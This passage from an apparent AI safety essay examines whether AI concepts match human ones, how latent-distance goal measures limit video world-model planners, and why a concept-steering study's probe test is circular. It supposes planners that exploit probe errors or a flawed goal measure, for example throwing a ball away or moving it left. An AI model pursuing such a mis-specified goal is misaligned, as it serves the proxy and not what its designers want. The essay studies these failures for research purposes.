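In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to explain why the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is so much more pessimistic. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI to use concepts alien to humans, "at least in the places which matter". When Wentworth adopts that one assumption, the rest of Yudkowsky's outlook seems to follow. Wentworth warns that the essay doesn't try to put the case as Yudkowsky would.

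Yudkowsky and Wentworth may agree about more than this suggests. Yudkowsky's response gave "easy to understand" as an example of a concept. Replying a year and a half later, Wentworth granted that an AI obviously wouldn't use that concept internally the way a person does, and wondered why it would need to. They still seem to disagree about which of an AI's concepts have to match people's. An AI could share people's concept of a ball but have a very different concept of "a plan that people would accept".

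An extreme thought experiment shows why that could matter. Suppose an AI predicts a philosopher's writing by simulating quantum fields, and its predictions match the real text in training. Designers then use it to judge what the philosopher would approve of in situations the philosopher never sees. The AI may have learned to track the philosopher's opinions, or the computer memory where the text was stored. An optimist can answer that the AI would have constantly practised turning fields into opinions, and that developers test models on text kept out of training. But the philosopher really wrote that text too, so such tests can't check predictions when there is no real text to compare them with.

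Finding familiar concepts in today's networks is good evidence for Wentworth's view of everyday objects, but weaker evidence about concepts such as acceptance, where mistakes would be harder to spot.

### Planning towards a picture

Many current planners avoid named concepts altogether and, like V-JEPA 2-AC, choose the plan whose predicted latent state is closest to an encoded picture of the goal. Villar-Corrales and colleagues use roughly this measure:

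cost = ½ [‖ŝ − g‖₁ + 1 − cos(ŝ, g)]

Here ŝ is the predicted state and g is the encoded goal. The first term adds up the differences between their numbers, and the cosine measures whether they point in the same direction.

The researchers tested it in simulated houses. A walker sees one second of video and a picture of the view from a place 2, 4 or 6 seconds' walk away. The planner considers 120 possible final positions, predicts the latent state for each, and averages the five with the lowest cost. To find out whether errors came from bad predictions or a bad goal measure, they then replaced each prediction with the encoding of the view the walker would actually see.

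| Final states and cost | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVJ-WM's predictions, latent distance | 82.4% | 76.6% | 68.3% |
| Exact views, same encoder, latent distance | 85.3% | 82.4% | 73.7% |
| Exact views, V-JEPA 2.1 L, latent distance | 84.3% | 82.8% | 71.7% |
| Exact views, V-JEPA 2 L, latent distance | 61.5% | 52.9% | 40.8% |
| True distance to the goal | 98.0% | 96.2% | 85.8% |

With the same encoder, perfect prediction would raise average success only from 76% to 80%, while using the true distance as the goal measure gives 93%. The goal measure therefore limits this planner more than the world model does. Most of the remaining failures end close to the goal, and Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that latent distance ranks nearby views too coarsely.

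The table also shows that distances from the researchers' own encoder and V-JEPA 2.1 are almost equally useful, even though the two trained on different material with different objectives. Distances from V-JEPA 2 are much less useful, although it belongs to the same family as V-JEPA 2.1. Good encoders may converge on similar geometry, but designers can't assume that any particular encoder will have that geometry.

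Latent distance is even less useful for faraway goals. Along the routes to 112 goals in other rooms, latent distance began to fall only within about 4 metres of the goal, roughly when the walker had turned the last corner. AVJ-WM reached 1.7% of these goals, while the same planner reached 46.5% when it used the true distance.

The measure also responds to unintended differences. A goal picture is still, but a walking camera records motion, so a walker passing through exactly the right place doesn't match the picture. The researchers therefore score each plan after two imagined seconds of standing still. When they trained a smaller version of AVJ-WM without any standing still, its success rate at reaching nearby goals in the simulator fell from 93.7% to 16.6%.

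Using a picture of a ball in a box as the goal would raise the same difficulty in a different form, because the distance covers the whole scene. Suppose that removing the ball changes the latent state by 10 and leaving the robot's arm in a different position changes it by 30. The planner would then select a plan that throws the ball away but returns the arm to its position in the picture, at a distance of 10 from the goal, over one that keeps the ball in the box but moves the arm, at a distance of 30.

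### Changing a concept by adding a vector

If a concept corresponds to a direction in the latent state, designers might be able to edit it as well as read it. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, from May 2026, tries this on VideoMAE, a 12-layer video network. Its "concept activation vector" is v = w/‖w‖, where w is the weight vector of a linear plausibility probe. Adding αv to every patch's vector at layer 5 raised the probe's estimate that a clip was impossible to 100% when α was 5, and lowered it to about 0% when α was −5.

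The study concludes that physical reasoning in the network can be steered. But the measure of success is the same layer-5 probe that supplied the vector. Before the probe converts its score h into a probability, the new score is

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖

where h is now the average of the patches' vectors and b is a constant. The score has to rise when α is positive, whatever the probe has learned. A probe trained on random labels would pass this test too.

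The study also reports that adding the vector after layer 5 had no effect, and takes this as evidence that the physics is located at or before that layer. But a change after layer 5 can't affect a probe at layer 5, so no other result was possible. Adding the vector at earlier layers did change the probe's output. This is slightly more informative, but networks of this type pass much of each layer's input straight through to the next, so the vector could have reached the probe largely unchanged.

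A convincing test would measure something other than the probe, such as the video the network reconstructs. The study leaves this for future work. The Othello experiments met that standard by showing that altering the latent state changed which moves the network predicted.

A learned direction can also be given the wrong name. The study calls its three concepts permanence, continuity and solidity, but IntPhys tests permanence, shape constancy and continuity, so the "solidity" direction comes from clips that test something else. Researchers choose these names, and the calculation does not show when one is wrong.

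### Reading the goal from predicted states

Designers could use a probe for in(ball, box) as the goal instead of a picture. But Xie and Alanwar found that a probe fitted to V-JEPA 2's encoder almost always misses a hidden ball when applied to the predictor's output, which a planner would use.

The probe wasn't used to choose actions, so what follows is an inference. A planner that used it would treat almost every plan that hides the ball as one that loses it. Given the choice, the robot would leave the lid open to keep the ball in view. If every plan involved closing the lid, the probe would give the planner almost no basis for choosing between them. The goal would fail even though the probe was accurate on every real image and the ball never moved.

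Fitting a second probe to predicted states might help, since Xie and Alanwar could still recover information about the ball from those states. But a planner searches for plans with high scores, so it also finds bad plans that the probe mistakenly scores highly. If a probe wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans and a planner evaluates 800 bad ones, about eight will pass.

Retraining the encoder can break a probe in a simpler way. In the rotated code described earlier, the ball's height is the second number minus the first, divided by √2. Suppose a new training run rotates the code by 45 degrees in the other direction. A ball at x = 3, y = 1 now has the code (2.83, −1.41), and the old formula gives −3 instead of 1. The formula now measures the horizontal position with its sign reversed, so a robot that uses it as a reward for raising the ball would move the ball to the left.

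Engineers can avoid this by freezing the encoder, as Villar-Corrales and colleagues did when they adapted their world model to navigation. If engineers do replace the encoder, they can run the old labelled images through the new one and refit the probe, which takes little work. The new probe will agree with the old one on the labelled images, but the labels don't determine its output when the photograph fills the view exactly.
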